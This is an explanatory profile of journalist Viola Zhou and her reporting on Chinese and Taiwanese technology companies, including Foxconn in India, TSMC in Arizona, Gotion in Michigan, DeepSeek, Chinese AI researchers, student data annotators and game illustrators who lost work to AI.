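# Viola Zhou: career and reporting on Chinese technology and AI

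## Who is Viola Zhou, and how did she come to cover Chinese technology?

Viola Zhou is a journalist in New York who covers China's technology industry for Rest of World, a nonprofit news organisation that reports on technology mainly outside the West. She writes about phone factories, shopping apps and battery makers, and since early 2025 she has written more and more about artificial intelligence and the people who build and use it. Early in her career she wrote about Chinese politics in Hong Kong, and she now reports on China largely from abroad.

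The Columbia Journalism Review called Zhou a senior reporter when it interviewed her in March 2025, as did the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations when it hosted her as a speaker the following month. On Bluesky, she calls herself a reporter covering "tech, AI, and manufacturing". Her latest post there, from 11 May 2026, links to a new Rest of World feature about Chinese AI researchers, so she was still writing for the organisation that month. She is probably still there in December 2026, since her profile names no other employer, but this is unconfirmed.

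### Politics first

In the May 2026 post, Zhou also wrote that the feature deals with "their (and my) STEM education", so she had at least some of the same schooling as the researchers she now writes about. She went into news rather than research, and her profile describes her route as "Hong Kong to New York".

The earliest newsroom in Zhou's published biographies is the South China Morning Post, the English-language Hong Kong daily, where she wrote about Chinese politics. It is unclear when she started there. In April 2025, NCUSCR credited her with more than ten years of reporting on Chinese tech, business and internet culture, which would date her first stories to about 2015 or slightly earlier. That count must include her time at the Post, but her next employer described her work there only as politics. Either she was already writing about the internet from a politics desk, or the NCUSCR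 biography slightly overstates how long she has covered technology.

Zhou next worked for Inkstone, an English-language digest of China stories and a unit of the company that published the Post. Inkstone promised coverage ranging from elite politics to business, technology and social media discussions, and its editors took "China" to include Hong Kong, Taiwan and the rest of the Chinese-speaking world. Her author page, Inkstone's *Viola Zhou*, lists her as a multimedia producer and has a 2019 copyright line. This places her there in or around that year, but the page doesn't include the dates she joined or left.

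By the end of 2021, she was covering Chinese politics and society for VICE World News, VICE's international news arm. Her author page, Vice's *Viola Zhou*, doesn't date its headlines, but the stories can be dated by the events they cover. *Hong Kong University Tears Down Memorial for Tiananmen Victims* is from December 2021, when the university removed the statue overnight. *China Calls This 'Democracy.' Hong Kongers Don't Buy It.* is from the same month and covers a low-turnout election held after Beijing rewrote the rules to exclude candidates it deemed unpatriotic. A later version of the page includes stories from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Its top story is *Chained Mother of 8 Exposes Horrors of Human Trafficking in China*, about a woman found in a shed and, more broadly, what happens to girls who disappear.

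The two versions list 23 stories. Seven are about the war in Ukraine or its fallout, and five of those cover the Chinese side: Beijing's reaction, trade with Russia, and a lone anti-war protester whom police took to a station. The job plainly included general news too, since the older list has stories about a dinosaur embryo and the mating habits of desert beetles.

Technology appears in some of these stories, nearly always as a way to write about something else. A story on Tesla's new showroom in Xinjiang is about doing business in a region where Beijing has suppressed Muslim minorities. Another covers the court case of a man who lifted his sleeping ex-girlfriend's eyelids to unlock her phone and took $24,000 from her digital wallet. A third explains why Chinese websites and apps had turned black and white, and why Taylor Swift's fans were postponing her birthday party by a day. Her birthday,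 13 December, is also China's memorial day for the victims of the Nanjing massacre. Judging by the headlines, none of the 23 stories is about a Chinese technology company as a business. Zhou seems to have come to the subject by writing about how the internet affects people's lives, and to have started covering the companies later.

Zhou won her first major prize during this period, for culture reporting. The Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) runs yearly awards for reporting on the region. On 16 June 2022, VICE Asia won the Award for Excellence in arts and culture reporting, the category's top prize for regional outlets, for an entry called "Reporting on pop culture in Asia" (SOPA, 2022). SOPA named Therese Reyes, Koh Ewe, Zhou and Junhyup Kwon as the journalists. The judges praised the stories for covering the commercial appeal of each genre and also its "occasionally more disturbing implications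 for wider society".

This was a team prize for a body of work. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2022) notes that the judges considered every story in a package, even where the list links only one. The organisers did not break the entry down by author, but Zhou presumably contributed the Chinese part, since NCUSCR says Chinese pop culture is one of the two subjects she has won awards for.

### Rest of World and the pull of DeepSeek

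Rest of World was publishing her stories by July 2022, so she moved there from VICE sometime between about March and July of that year. March is only the earliest likely date, because she may have written more for VICE after the later list.

Her new employer, Rest of World, was already strong in the subjects that would make up much of her work. In the same 2022 awards, according to the SOPA list, it won the top regional prizes for both technology and business reporting. The business entry was about how Asia's supply chain kept going. The technology entry was a project by ten journalists on gig workers and the algorithms that manage them, with reporting from cities including Addis Ababa, Bangalore and Colombo. One of the ten, Nilesh Christopher, later wrote with Zhou about Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones.

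Their 2023 feature about Foxconn's move beyond China and its trouble starting iPhone production in India won Zhou her second SOPA prize, an honorable mention in regional technology reporting (SOPA, 2024). The top award went to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty for an investigation of Kyrgyz and Kazakh companies that sent Western technology to firms linked to the Russian war effort. The judges called the Foxconn story "engrossing and insightful" and singled out its scenes of workers and managers dealing with one another.

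She has also won awards from SABEW, an American association of business journalists. NCUSCR credits her with "multiple SABEW and SOPA Awards" for work on Foxconn in India and on Chinese pop culture, but it gives no years and does not say which organization gave which award. The SABEW awards may be for the Foxconn work, since it is the more natural subject for a business prize, but that is a guess.

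Zhou kept writing about online life, as she had at VICE. In 2023 she wrote an article for Rest of World about Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle app also known as RedNote. She later described the article as a portrait of an "ultra-consumerist" service that shows young women a polished and often unattainable way of life. When large numbers of Americans joined the app in January 2025, she noted on Bluesky that they asked about the war in Ukraine, the Chinese government and gay people, subjects on which Chinese users know when to censor themselves. Some local users were warning the newcomers to avoid "politics, religion, and drugs".

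That same month DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a large language model. Such a model has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it produces whole answers by repeating that prediction. A chatbot lets people talk to a large language model, and DeepSeek's chatbot has the same name as the company. CJR wrote that DeepSeek startled Silicon Valley by matching recent models from the American company OpenAI for a fraction of the cost and hardware. American firms had not expected serious competition from China, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

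Zhou was more cautious. She agreed that DeepSeek's result weakened the idea that better models always need more chips. But she told CJR that the company had started buying chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia very early and had used that stockpile for its first research. The cheaper training method also built on earlier Silicon Valley work that had used many chips, so R1 does not prove that a company can do without them.

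Zhou still admitted to some surprise. She said in the interview that before DeepSeek, she too had held the stereotype that China's best students and scientists tend to end up in the United States. One of her early stories on the company, a Rest of World article about China's pool of AI talent that she posted on 5 February 2025, challenged that assumption. For the article, a researcher at a leading Silicon Valley company described hiring brilliant Chinese interns, some of whom then turned down full-time offers and went home.

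Her feed roughly shows the shift toward AI that followed. Between January and April 2025 she announced four new Rest of World stories, which were the one on AI talent, one on Foxconn, and two on cheap Chinese online shopping. One of the shopping stories exposed merchants who used fake labels to get the US postal service to deliver their parcels free. From August 2025 to May 2026 she announced four more, three of them about AI. One covers Egune AI, a Mongolian startup that was training language models for its own country's language and nomadic traditions with 128 GPUs, the specialised chips on which such models run. Another, which the Guardian reprinted in October 2025, is about her mother's use of DeepSeek as a doctor. The third is the feature on Chinese AI researchers. The remaining story was an interview with Hu Anyan, who wrote *I Deliver Parcels in Beijing*. Eight posts are a small sample,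 and she does not announce everything she writes. For example, the feed omits a story on the battery company Gotion that CJR mentioned as recent in March 2025.

### Reporting on China from New York

When CJR asked Zhou what was hardest about the beat, she said, "I sometimes joke that Chinese people don't talk," meaning people in the technology business. The first reason she gave was that attention is bad for Chinese tech entrepreneurs, so founders have to lie low after a success, whereas an American chief executive would be on television the next day and collecting followers online.

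Potential sources have another reason to be reluctant to talk to English-language reporters. They fear that their words will end up in a story about the United States against China, and Zhou said that she understands the fear. The state runs most of China's mainstream media, so a founder who talks to a domestic outlet can be fairly sure that the article will not sound critical of the authorities. A foreign reporter can't offer that assurance. People who have to keep doing business in China can't know whether the article will be flattering or damaging, so it is safer for them to stay silent even if they have nothing to hide.

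Reporters could overcome some of this by working in person, but few can get there. Journalists who work for foreign outlets find it very hard to get a visa, Zhou said, and China does not usually allow its own citizens to work as foreign correspondents inside the country, so a newsroom that cannot send its own staff cannot appoint a Chinese reporter who lives there instead. Most journalists on the beat, including Zhou, therefore work remotely, which she described as "stalking people on the internet or doing phone calls".

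Her work on DeepSeek is a good example of the method. After the release, she looked up the company's researchers and found many of them suddenly very active on X, discussing technical problems with people at American companies. She told CJR that she could not follow the technical content, but she was struck by how proud the researchers were of what they had made and how eager they were to show it to their peers. The headlines about national rivalry had left this out, and she found it without a visa or an interview.

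The people who posted also chose to do so publicly, on an American platform, to an audience of foreign colleagues, and they had good reason to sound open and collegial. Colleagues who kept quiet may have felt the same way or quite differently, and there is no way to tell which from posts on X. Zhou allowed for some of this herself, adding that there might be "some sense of nationalism" involved and that politics was not irrelevant.

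The same constraints may have influenced which stories she takes on. A reporter who cannot easily work inside China can still cover an iPhone plant in India, a researcher in Silicon Valley, American shoppers stocking up on Temu before a tariff change, and her own mother. These choices also partly reflect Rest of World's remit and the expansion of Chinese companies abroad. But a founder in Hangzhou who does not want to talk is much harder to reach from New York, and her coverage is likely to be thinner there.

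## What has she reported about Chinese and Taiwanese companies and their workers?

Zhou's main factory stories follow Chinese and Taiwanese companies trying to open plants abroad: Foxconn in India, the chipmaker TSMC in Arizona, and the battery company Gotion in Michigan. The first two are mostly about the plants' workers. The third is about the neighbours of a proposed plant that Gotion never built.

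### Foxconn in India

*Inside Foxconn's Struggle to Make iPhones in India* (Zhou and Christopher, 2023) describes Foxconn's attempt to repeat in southern India what it had done in China. Rest of World published the feature, which won the SOPA mention, on 28 November 2023. Foxconn's plant in Sunguvarchatram was then still assembling fewer than 10% of all iPhone 15s, according to people familiar with the matter.

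Many of the workers on the Indian assembly lines are women, as they were in China. Jenny Chan, a sociologist in Hong Kong who studies labour at Foxconn, told the reporters that managers at companies like Foxconn preferred women because they thought women were more obedient. Rural women who moved to Chinese cities in the 1980s also had few other job options. Zhou later told Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's interview *Culture Clash in TSMC's Phoenix Fab* that women in India were leaving their villages for the first time to do very hard work for fairly low pay.

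Zhou and Christopher also spoke to staff whom Foxconn had sent to India from abroad. Several liked the Indian habit of taking tea breaks, chatting with colleagues and going home on time. In Foxconn's Chinese factories, people give up leave and stay late to impress their bosses. The expatriates called the Chinese workplace too "involuted", after *neijuan* (involution), a popular Chinese word for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. One engineer joked, "Gradually, we're bringing involution to India," and the expatriates knew that they were helping to spread a way of working that can be unhealthy.

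In January 2025, Zhou and Selina Cheng broke the news that Foxconn was having trouble sending Chinese staff and equipment to its Indian plants. This fits Zhou's earlier comment to ChinaTalk that labour is cheaper in India but the supplier network is not ready.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, or Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips that companies such as Apple and Nvidia design, and it leads the world in making the most advanced ones. In May 2020, an American official announced that TSMC would build a $12 billion plant in Phoenix. By the end of 2022, after the CHIPS Act had set aside $53 billion for the American chip industry, TSMC had raised its planned investment to $40 billion.

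Rest of World published Zhou's feature on the plant, *TSMC's debacle in the American desert*, in April 2024. She had spent four months on it, visited Phoenix in February and interviewed more than 20 current and former employees from the United States and Taiwan. All asked for anonymity because they had no permission to talk or feared retaliation. TSMC did not answer a detailed list of questions. About 2,200 people worked at the site, so her interviewees were a small sample, and people who left a job unhappy are probably more willing to talk than people who like it. Still, the American and Taiwanese engineers agreed on much of what had happened and differed mostly on who was to blame.

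The central character is "Bruce", a young American engineer. In 2021, TSMC flew him and about 600 other new American hires to Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to train at its most advanced mass-production plant. Nearly everyone there spoke Mandarin or Taiwanese. One manager told an American to follow the daily handover meetings by looking at the slides. Another trainee was not allowed to upload work documents to Google Translate, so he copied the Chinese characters by hand into a handwriting recognition program. Several trainees said they mostly watched and rarely got to solve problems themselves. Bruce compared this to learning maths by watching the teacher.

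The Americans also objected to how managers treated them. Two engineers said one department ran "stress tests", in which managers announced work due the same day or week to see whether the Americans would give up their free time. One employee said managers shamed Americans in front of their colleagues. Others were willing to work long hours but found that the work was often unnecessary. Dozens of trainees, if not more, quit before the training ended, and those who moved to Phoenix found little improvement. They resented the weekly reports and slide presentations, and Bruce was annoyed that Taiwanese colleagues stayed late at the office, "just doing it for show".

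The Taiwanese engineers also had complaints. In Taiwan, they were used to 12-hour days, calls outside working hours and harsh bosses, and many felt that the pay and prestige made up for it. They found the Americans arrogant, carefree and too ready to question orders. Some thought management was spoiling the Americans with high salaries, less work and early finishes. Zhou described a vicious circle to ChinaTalk in which the Americans got poor training, managers then decided they were too much trouble, and the work went to Taiwanese staff, who became resentful as it piled up. The Americans then got even less practice.

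In the most serious claim, five former American employees said that engineers sometimes falsified or cherry-picked data for managers and customers. Schneider found this hard to reconcile with TSMC being the world's best chip manufacturer. Zhou had asked engineers whether the practice affected the actual chips, and their answers suggested to her that much of it resulted from bad management. Managers asked for measurements that the engineers considered irrelevant and had no time to take, so some of them made the numbers up. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from engineers, who have a reason to blame their managers. It also doesn't establish what customers were told.

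TSMC tried to adapt by loosening restrictions on company phones so that staff could use Instagram, YouTube and Spotify, and by giving Taiwanese managers classes in English and American culture. Instructors told the managers not to shout at employees in public. A former staff member who worked on the programme said the managers agreed but then forgot in the heat of the moment.

It is less clear how much any of this contributed to the plant's delay. In mid-2023, TSMC moved the start of production from 2024 to 2025 and blamed a shortage of skilled workers. Construction unions complained of safety hazards and questioned whether the company was looking for an excuse to bring in cheap labour from Taiwan. The building was late, and TSMC sent some engineers to oversee construction crews or work remotely for the plant in Tainan. Friction between engineers can't have been the main reason the building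 was unfinished. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in February 2024, although construction had begun about a year later than in Arizona. The Japanese project had strong government support and a workforce that worked around the clock, and it was for less advanced chips.

#### Culture or economics?

In the ChinaTalk interview, Zhou said that "cultural difference" did not explain everything she had seen. She argued that people in Asia have fewer good jobs to choose from, and that many in China and Taiwan would like to work for a foreign company because the hours are better. An American engineer in Phoenix can complain and risk losing the job, but a Taiwanese colleague on a company visa can't easily move to another employer.

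One engineer who had worked at both TSMC and Intel, which was also expanding in Arizona, told Zhou that Taiwanese colleagues had asked him about vacancies at Intel because they, like the Americans, expected an easier life there. Older engineers also say that staff at Intel and Texas Instruments worked 12-hour days 30 years ago, so long hours are not peculiar to East Asia. But pride in the company matters too. One Taiwanese engineer shared some of the Americans' frustrations but still believed that hard work had made TSMC number one. "It's my religion," he said.

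The same argument helps explain the difference between Arizona and India. Schneider thought the quality of the other jobs available was key, because even a hard factory job is better than farming for many Indian women, while engineers in Phoenix have plenty of alternatives. Zhou added that Foxconn's move makes natural economic sense and geopolitics only sped it up a little, whereas TSMC's move to America "probably would never have happened without politics". Schneider was less sure, because most of TSMC's customers are American and can fly to Phoenix more easily than to Taiwan. Chang-Tai Hsieh, a University of Chicago economist whom Zhou interviewed for the feature, was closer to Zhou's view. He expected lower profits from the American plants and thought TSMC needed Phoenix only to keep the US government on its side.

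#### Was it a debacle?

G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, told Zhou that TSMC had "tried to make Arizona Taiwanese" and that this was not going to work. But in *TSMC in Arizona*, a newsletter piece subtitled "Debacle or Challenge?", he complained about talk of "stereotypical culture wars" at the plant, though he did not name Zhou's article. He argued that a culture clash is a phase companies may have to pass through when they build in a new country, and that earlier projects had done well by making both sides feel part of one team. He wrote that TSMC would succeed in Arizona "because they must", given how much money and reputation it had put into the project.

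The two statements are compatible if TSMC changes how it manages people. The second argument is weak on its own, since companies sometimes abandon expensive projects, but his prediction has held up well. By about the end of 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, the site had more than 3,000 employees and was making Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors and advanced chips for Apple. TSMC had raised its planned investment to $165 billion, for at least eight facilities.

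So "debacle" was too strong a word, at least for the plant's output. The complaints about management may still be valid even though the production line works. C.M. Lai, who runs the American business of a Taiwanese firm that builds chip plants, told Nikkei Asia that anyone who tries to enforce an Asian management style in Arizona is unlikely to succeed. He also said his company had underestimated costs and the wait for permits. One of his project managers said an electrical inspection he had expected to take a day took three months. TSMC blamed a shortage of workers, slow permits and an incomplete local supply chain.

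The larger investment also changes TSMC's incentives. Zhou had told ChinaTalk that if the United States wanted only a small number of chips, TSMC could run the plant slowly and absorb the extra cost, but that a big plant that had to make money would need to keep its American staff from leaving for Intel. TSMC now plans a very big plant, so it has much more reason than it had when Bruce resigned in 2023 to treat its American staff better.

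### Gotion in Michigan

Gotion, the American subsidiary of a Chinese battery maker, faced opposition before it had a factory to run. In October 2022, it announced a $2.36 billion plant near Big Rapids, Michigan, with 2,350 jobs. Zhou's March 2025 article for Rest of World, *How Gotion’s factory sparked a political meltdown in a small Michigan town*, covers the fight that followed. Supporters of the plant were known as "Pro Gos" and opponents as "No Gos".

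The two sides had little success persuading each other. Chuck Thelen, a Gotion executive, wanted to prove that the company's products were safe, so he brought a jar of lithium iron phosphate, the dark grey powder central to its batteries, to a township board meeting. He had already tasted some in private. After reading out the safety guidelines, he dipped a finger in the jar, licked it and told the audience, "That's how non-toxic this material is," but the No Gos were not impressed.

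Thelen could show that the powder was harmless, but residents also worried about who owned the company, which he could not change. Razdan reported in *The US town, the Chinese company and the bankrupting battle* that they saw the plant as a "Trojan horse" for the influence of the Chinese Communist Party, and also feared environmental damage and changes to their way of life. The site included more than 24 hectares of protected wetlands. Other residents objected to the public subsidies.

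But the effect of Chinese ownership varied from place to place. In *How a Chinese battery factory sparked a political meltdown*, the photographer French contrasted Big Rapids with Manteno, Illinois, where Gotion was building another factory with enthusiastic local support. National suspicion of China was much the same in both towns, so local politics must explain some of the difference.

In Michigan, opponents of the plant had won control of the local government long before Zhou's story appeared. In late 2023, voters in Green Charter Township, which has roughly 3,000 people, recalled five officials who had supported the plant, and two others resigned. Their replacements refused to issue the permits, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Gotion sued the township in March 2024. The company's lawyer said it had faced threats, unfounded accusations and "anti-China sentiment". Gotion won an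 injunction but did not build the plant. Michigan Public's *Gotion halts Mecosta County EV battery plant work* (2025) reported that the company paused the project in April 2025, just after Zhou's feature, while the case went to a federal appeals court.

The project is over. Michigan declared Gotion in default in the autumn of 2025, and in January 2026 the state's attorney general demanded the state's money back. For a while, the township seemed likely to pay heavily for stopping the plant. The Next Web's *A Michigan township killed a $2.4 billion Chinese battery plant*, from June 2026, put Gotion's claim at hundreds of millions of dollars and warned that it could bankrupt the township.

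The township has avoided ruin. On 30 November 2026, a state board voted 10–0 for a settlement that also ends the lawsuit. According to WYBR's *MEDC approves final Gotion settlement, ends battery plant project*, Gotion gets $1 in damages and hands over the empty site of about 270 acres, but it doesn't have to repay the roughly $24 million in state money that paid for the land. Mencarini (2026), in *MEDC board agrees to settlement with Gotion over failed EV battery deal*, reported that an economic development group involved in the project will return unused grants, with about $2 million in interest, and that the state will get back tens of millions of dollars in all.

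### Layoffs, shopping apps and couriers

In 2022, Zhou also reported on layoffs at China's internet companies, where many employees worked a "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. The Taiwanese engineers told her that pay and prestige had made their own long hours worthwhile. Layoffs make such hours harder to justify, because employees can work them and still lose their jobs.

Her stories on shopping, including the one on Xiaohongshu, are more about the customers and sellers. The two from 2025 concern Temu, an app that sells very cheap goods from China to customers abroad. In one, merchants used fake postage labels, which presumably helped them keep prices low. In the other, Americans stocked up to get ahead of new tariffs. The low prices thus depended partly on unpaid postage and tariff rules, as well as on cheap manufacturing.

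In November 2025, Zhou published an interview with Hu Anyan, a former courier. Unlike the TSMC engineers, Hu could talk about his work under his own name because he had already left the job and written a book about it.

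## What has she reported about the people who build AI, and how does she see the US-China race?

Pay varies far more in the AI industry than in a phone factory. In 2023, Zhou wrote about Chinese students who labelled data for as little as $137 a month, and in 2026 about Chinese researchers in California whose pay ran from $500,000 to $50 million. Between these stories she covered DeepSeek, whose staff are her main example when she talks about the US-China race.

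### Skipping Silicon Valley

Zhou's February 2025 article for Rest of World, *DeepSeek’s rise shows why China’s top AI talent is skipping Silicon Valley*, explains where DeepSeek found the researchers who built R1. The company had recruited recent graduates and interns from China's top universities. More Chinese researchers were also choosing to work in China because of visa hurdles and high living costs in the United States.

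One of them was Zizheng Pan, who finished an internship at Nvidia in 2023 and then joined DeepSeek, a startup in eastern China. *The Rise of DeepSeek Partially Tied to Chinese Talents’ New Career Choice* (Sun, 2025) retold Zhou's story with material from other outlets and quoted Pan's mentor at Nvidia, Zhiding Yu. In January 2025, after R1 had made Pan's choice look clever, Yu wrote that China's best people "don't have to succeed only in a U.S. company". Pan can't have joined DeepSeek for its fame, though, because it was still little known when he chose it.

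An AI researcher at a big American company said more broadly that "many Chinese students are no longer that interested in full-time jobs in America." According to Sun, people who know the industry also mentioned being close to family and getting an important role early in a career. Yu Zhou, a Vassar College professor, compared DeepSeek's researchers to the founders of China's first internet companies, who took Google and Microsoft as their models. The professor said today's "young people were inspired by new technology developments such as OpenAI".

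However, most of DeepSeek's researchers never had a job in the United States. In May 2025, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that more than half of them had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of those had returned to China. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, updated the count in 2026, when the company's papers had 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions.

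Careers like Pan's may be more common among DeepSeek's core staff. Hoover identified 31 people who appear on all seven of the company's main papers, and only ten of them had spent their whole recorded careers in China. So the story about returning interns probably fits some important hires but not the typical one.

### Pride, business and chips

In her March 2025 interview with CJR, Zhou said that a common stereotype in American coverage is that every Chinese business, and even every individual, is trying to compete with America. In her experience, researchers want to impress their peers and build a personal brand, and companies want to build a company brand. Chinese researchers follow American work very closely, but she thinks they are looking for ideas that will help their employers survive in a crowded market at home.

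In Zhou's account, founders would like to get out of the tech war altogether. The people behind TikTok wanted American users and ended up in a political fight. Chinese companies face many regulations at home and American suspicion when they expand abroad, so the rivalry mostly costs them money.

Zhou also said there is more cooperation than people think, especially in open-source research, where developers publish their models for others to use and build on. A data analysis by her colleague Khadija Alam, which Zhou shared in January 2025, provides some evidence for this beyond Zhou's interviews. Alam found that American and Chinese AI researchers work with each other more than with researchers from any other country.

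This account of what drives the researchers is convincing, but it explains less about the race between the two countries, because a government can use a breakthrough whatever its inventors intended. PBS reported in August 2026 that Beijing is pushing AI into many industries through its "AI Plus" initiative, partly to gain an edge over the United States. Zhou did not claim otherwise. Asked about the American panic over DeepSeek, she called R1 a reminder of how strong China's talent pool is and said people could debate whether it was a political threat.

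Zhou credited part of DeepSeek's success to its stockpile of Nvidia chips, but she also said that the United States is "in some way pushing" Chinese companies to be more creative and rely less on American hardware. Both can be true, since a company can start with a stockpile and use chips more sparingly as the supply runs down. But DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of how a ban affects companies without a stockpile.

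Zhou said Washington can ban the export of equipment, but it is very hard to stop the flow of knowledge when both sides have smart people who can read each other's research. Even the equipment bans can be evaded, and she mentioned chip smuggling as one of the ways.

Zhou said in the same interview that DeepSeek's success did not mean Chinese companies were overtaking Silicon Valley in AI research. The gap has narrowed since then. Kynge (2026), in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, wrote that Chinese models were catching up with their American rivals and that Beijing wanted to set the rules for how the world uses AI.

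### The whiz kids

Fifteen months after the story about talent skipping Silicon Valley, Zhou published *The Chinese whiz kids of Silicon Valley* (Zhou, May 2026), about people who had gone there. It appears to be her latest story on AI. She interviewed more than two dozen people, attended NeurIPS (the field's leading research conference), and stayed five nights in the "Facebook House", where Mark Zuckerberg once lived.

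Longreads, a site that recommends long journalism, picked the feature the same week and noted that Zhou had spent six months on it. Five people were living in the house when she visited. Elvis had Zuckerberg's old room, and his younger brother was working on an AI startup. When Zhou told another resident, a young Chinese woman, that she worked in the media and wasn't founding a company, the woman gave her a pitying look and said, "That's okay."

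Zhou would have learned little of this from the remote reporting she usually has to do. To write about DeepSeek, she had read researchers' posts on X, whereas here she could watch people at home. On Bluesky, she called her subjects "Chinese math kids turned AI superstars". She had some of the same schooling, which probably helped her report on them but may also have made her more sympathetic to them. Her subjects are unlikely to be typical of Chinese engineers in California, since they live in Zuckerberg's old house and let a reporter stay.

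The people Zhou interviewed who build AI are single-minded about it. "Everything else has become irrelevant," one told her, and another said of life outside AI, "Other things are just not as cool." They have high hopes for a world that runs on AI, but despite their high pay, they also worry about money and politics.

They also fear that AI will automate their own jobs. The industry's goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. After R1 came out, the DeepSeek researcher Deli Chen wrote that the company wanted to make "open-source AGI a reality for everyone". Such a system could presumably do much of an AI researcher's work too, so the people building it have an unusually direct reason to worry about their jobs.

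The people she interviewed expressed those hopes and fears. Zhou herself appears not to have commented publicly on AI takeover, regulation or alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

She concludes that many of the highly paid researchers will stay in the background, which fits what is known about where Chinese researchers in America end up.

### How many stay?

The best available test of Zhou's account is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), by Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They started with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three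 were in other countries.

That seems to undercut the headline about skipping Silicon Valley. Historically, about 90% of Chinese students who earned doctorates in America have stayed, so the years of tension had hardly changed this group's behaviour. The United States had begun restricting student visas in 2018, and prosecutors had charged a number of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the US government had racially profiled them.

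But everyone in the sample was already in America by 2019, and many have since become professors or joined large companies. Zhou's February 2025 story is about younger people with less to give up. The evidence on them is thinner, but it fits her account. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of these top researchers who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never leave China, though they warn that the data is limited.

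So Zhou was probably right about the direction of the trend among new graduates, but the headline was too broad, because "top talent" also includes the established researchers, nearly all of whom stayed.

The few who left have had a large effect. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China, and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Many American startups now build their products on Moonshot's Kimi models and other open Chinese models. His career supports Zhou's point that knowledge crosses the border easily, in this case in both directions.

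The same data is relevant to her conclusion about staying in the background. Three of the 87 who remained in America had founded startups there. Of the ten who went to China, two had founded startups and two more had leading roles at big technology companies. This fits the idea that returning can get a researcher to the top faster, but the numbers are tiny, and some people may have gone back because they already had a company to start or an offer to lead one.

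### A Mongolian alternative

Zhou has reported on companies outside the US and China, for which it matters less which of the two countries wins the AI race. *The Mongolian startup defying Big Tech with its own LLM* (Zhou, August 2025) describes Egune AI as one of several companies in smaller nations that are building language models to depend less on both American and Chinese technology giants.

Egune's founder, Badral Sanlig, told a columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) that he had been frustrated by how badly foreign chatbots handled Mongolian. "Nobody helps us, because our market is too small," he said. The columnist argued that it is nearly impossible to build a model from scratch that can rival those of OpenAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and that countries that try will spend a lot of money and talent on something largely symbolic.

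Egune AI can't compete on money. It announced a $3.5 million investment from Golomt Bank, one of Mongolia's largest, at a valuation of $38.5 million, less than the highest pay in Zhou's whiz kids feature. But it only needs a model that is better at Mongolian than the foreign ones, not the best model in the world. The danger is that foreign models also keep getting better at Mongolian as they improve overall.

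### The bottom of the industry

Long before DeepSeek was famous, Zhou wrote about workers AI companies needed but paid badly. In *China’s AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, Zhou and Chen (2023) investigated data annotation, which means labelling raw material so that an AI system can learn from it. An annotator might draw a box around every car in a street scene or sort audio files by keyword.

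Vocational students in China have to complete an internship to graduate, and some schools were sending them to annotation companies. "Lucy", who studied computer science in Shandong province, expected to learn programming, but in 2021 she spent four months telling trees from pedestrians in driving videos and tagging images of children in surveillance footage. She earned just over 1,000 yuan ($137) a month, about 80% of the local minimum wage. Another student, who drew boxes on street scenes for a carmaker 60 hours a week, envied classmates who had interned at a garage because she thought they learned more.

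Managers at annotation firms in three regions admitted that they used students because they could pay them less and did not have to cover their social security. Two of them said schools often took a commission, which a recruiter in Jiangsu province said could be up to half the student's pay. One business owner guessed that student interns made up 20% to 30% of the country's annotators. That estimate is anonymous and may be far from the true figure, but the managers had little reason to invent the rest, since it makes them look bad.

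In January 2022, the education ministry required employers to pay interns the minimum wage, banned school commissions and prohibited "simple, repetitive work". Several of the worst cases in the article predate these rules. But that same year, a student in Jiuquan, a city in one of China's poorest provinces, wrote on the mayor's message board that a school was making more than 160 students label data for the search company Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu told the reporters that it was unaware of this and that it prioritised labour rights.

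Jenny Chan, the sociologist who had studied Foxconn's workers, called the interns "unfree labor" because students would find it hard to complain to the teachers who sent them there. A few had chosen the work. Xu, a communications student, applied to the AI company iFlytek to improve her CV and ended up annotating data. "We are workers at the bottom of the AI industry," she said.

### The illustrators, and who came next

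In April 2023, Zhou wrote about people who were losing work to AI, unlike the annotators, who had work because of it. For *AI is already taking video game illustrators' jobs in China*, published by Rest of World, she spoke to seven game illustrators a few months after Chinese studios began using image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions.

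Amber Yu, a freelancer, used to earn 3,000 to 7,000 yuan ($430 to $1,000) for a promotional poster that took her a week. From February 2023, companies offered her only small fixes to AI images, such as correcting crooked body parts, at a tenth of the price. She planned to train an AI program on her own drawings because, she said, "I have to eat," though she thought it "despicable" that programs trained on human art should replace the artists.

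At a studio in Chongqing, five of 15 character illustrators had lost their jobs that year, and their colleague Xu Yingying believed AI was partly to blame. An artist at a leading game company in Guangdong said that staff who used to draw one scene or character a day could now give their bosses 40 to choose from. They were also staying later, each trying to outproduce the others before the layoffs came. The Foxconn expatriates in India would have called this involution. "[AI] made us more productive but also more exhausted," the artist said.

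In the story, Leo Li, a recruiter in Hangzhou, said illustration jobs had fallen by about 70% in a year, and he blamed regulation and the slow economy as well as AI. Studios had been using image generators for only a few months of that year, so AI probably caused less than half of the fall. Zigi Mo, who ran a studio in Chengdu, said the programs couldn't meet clients' specific needs and had not replaced anyone at his company.

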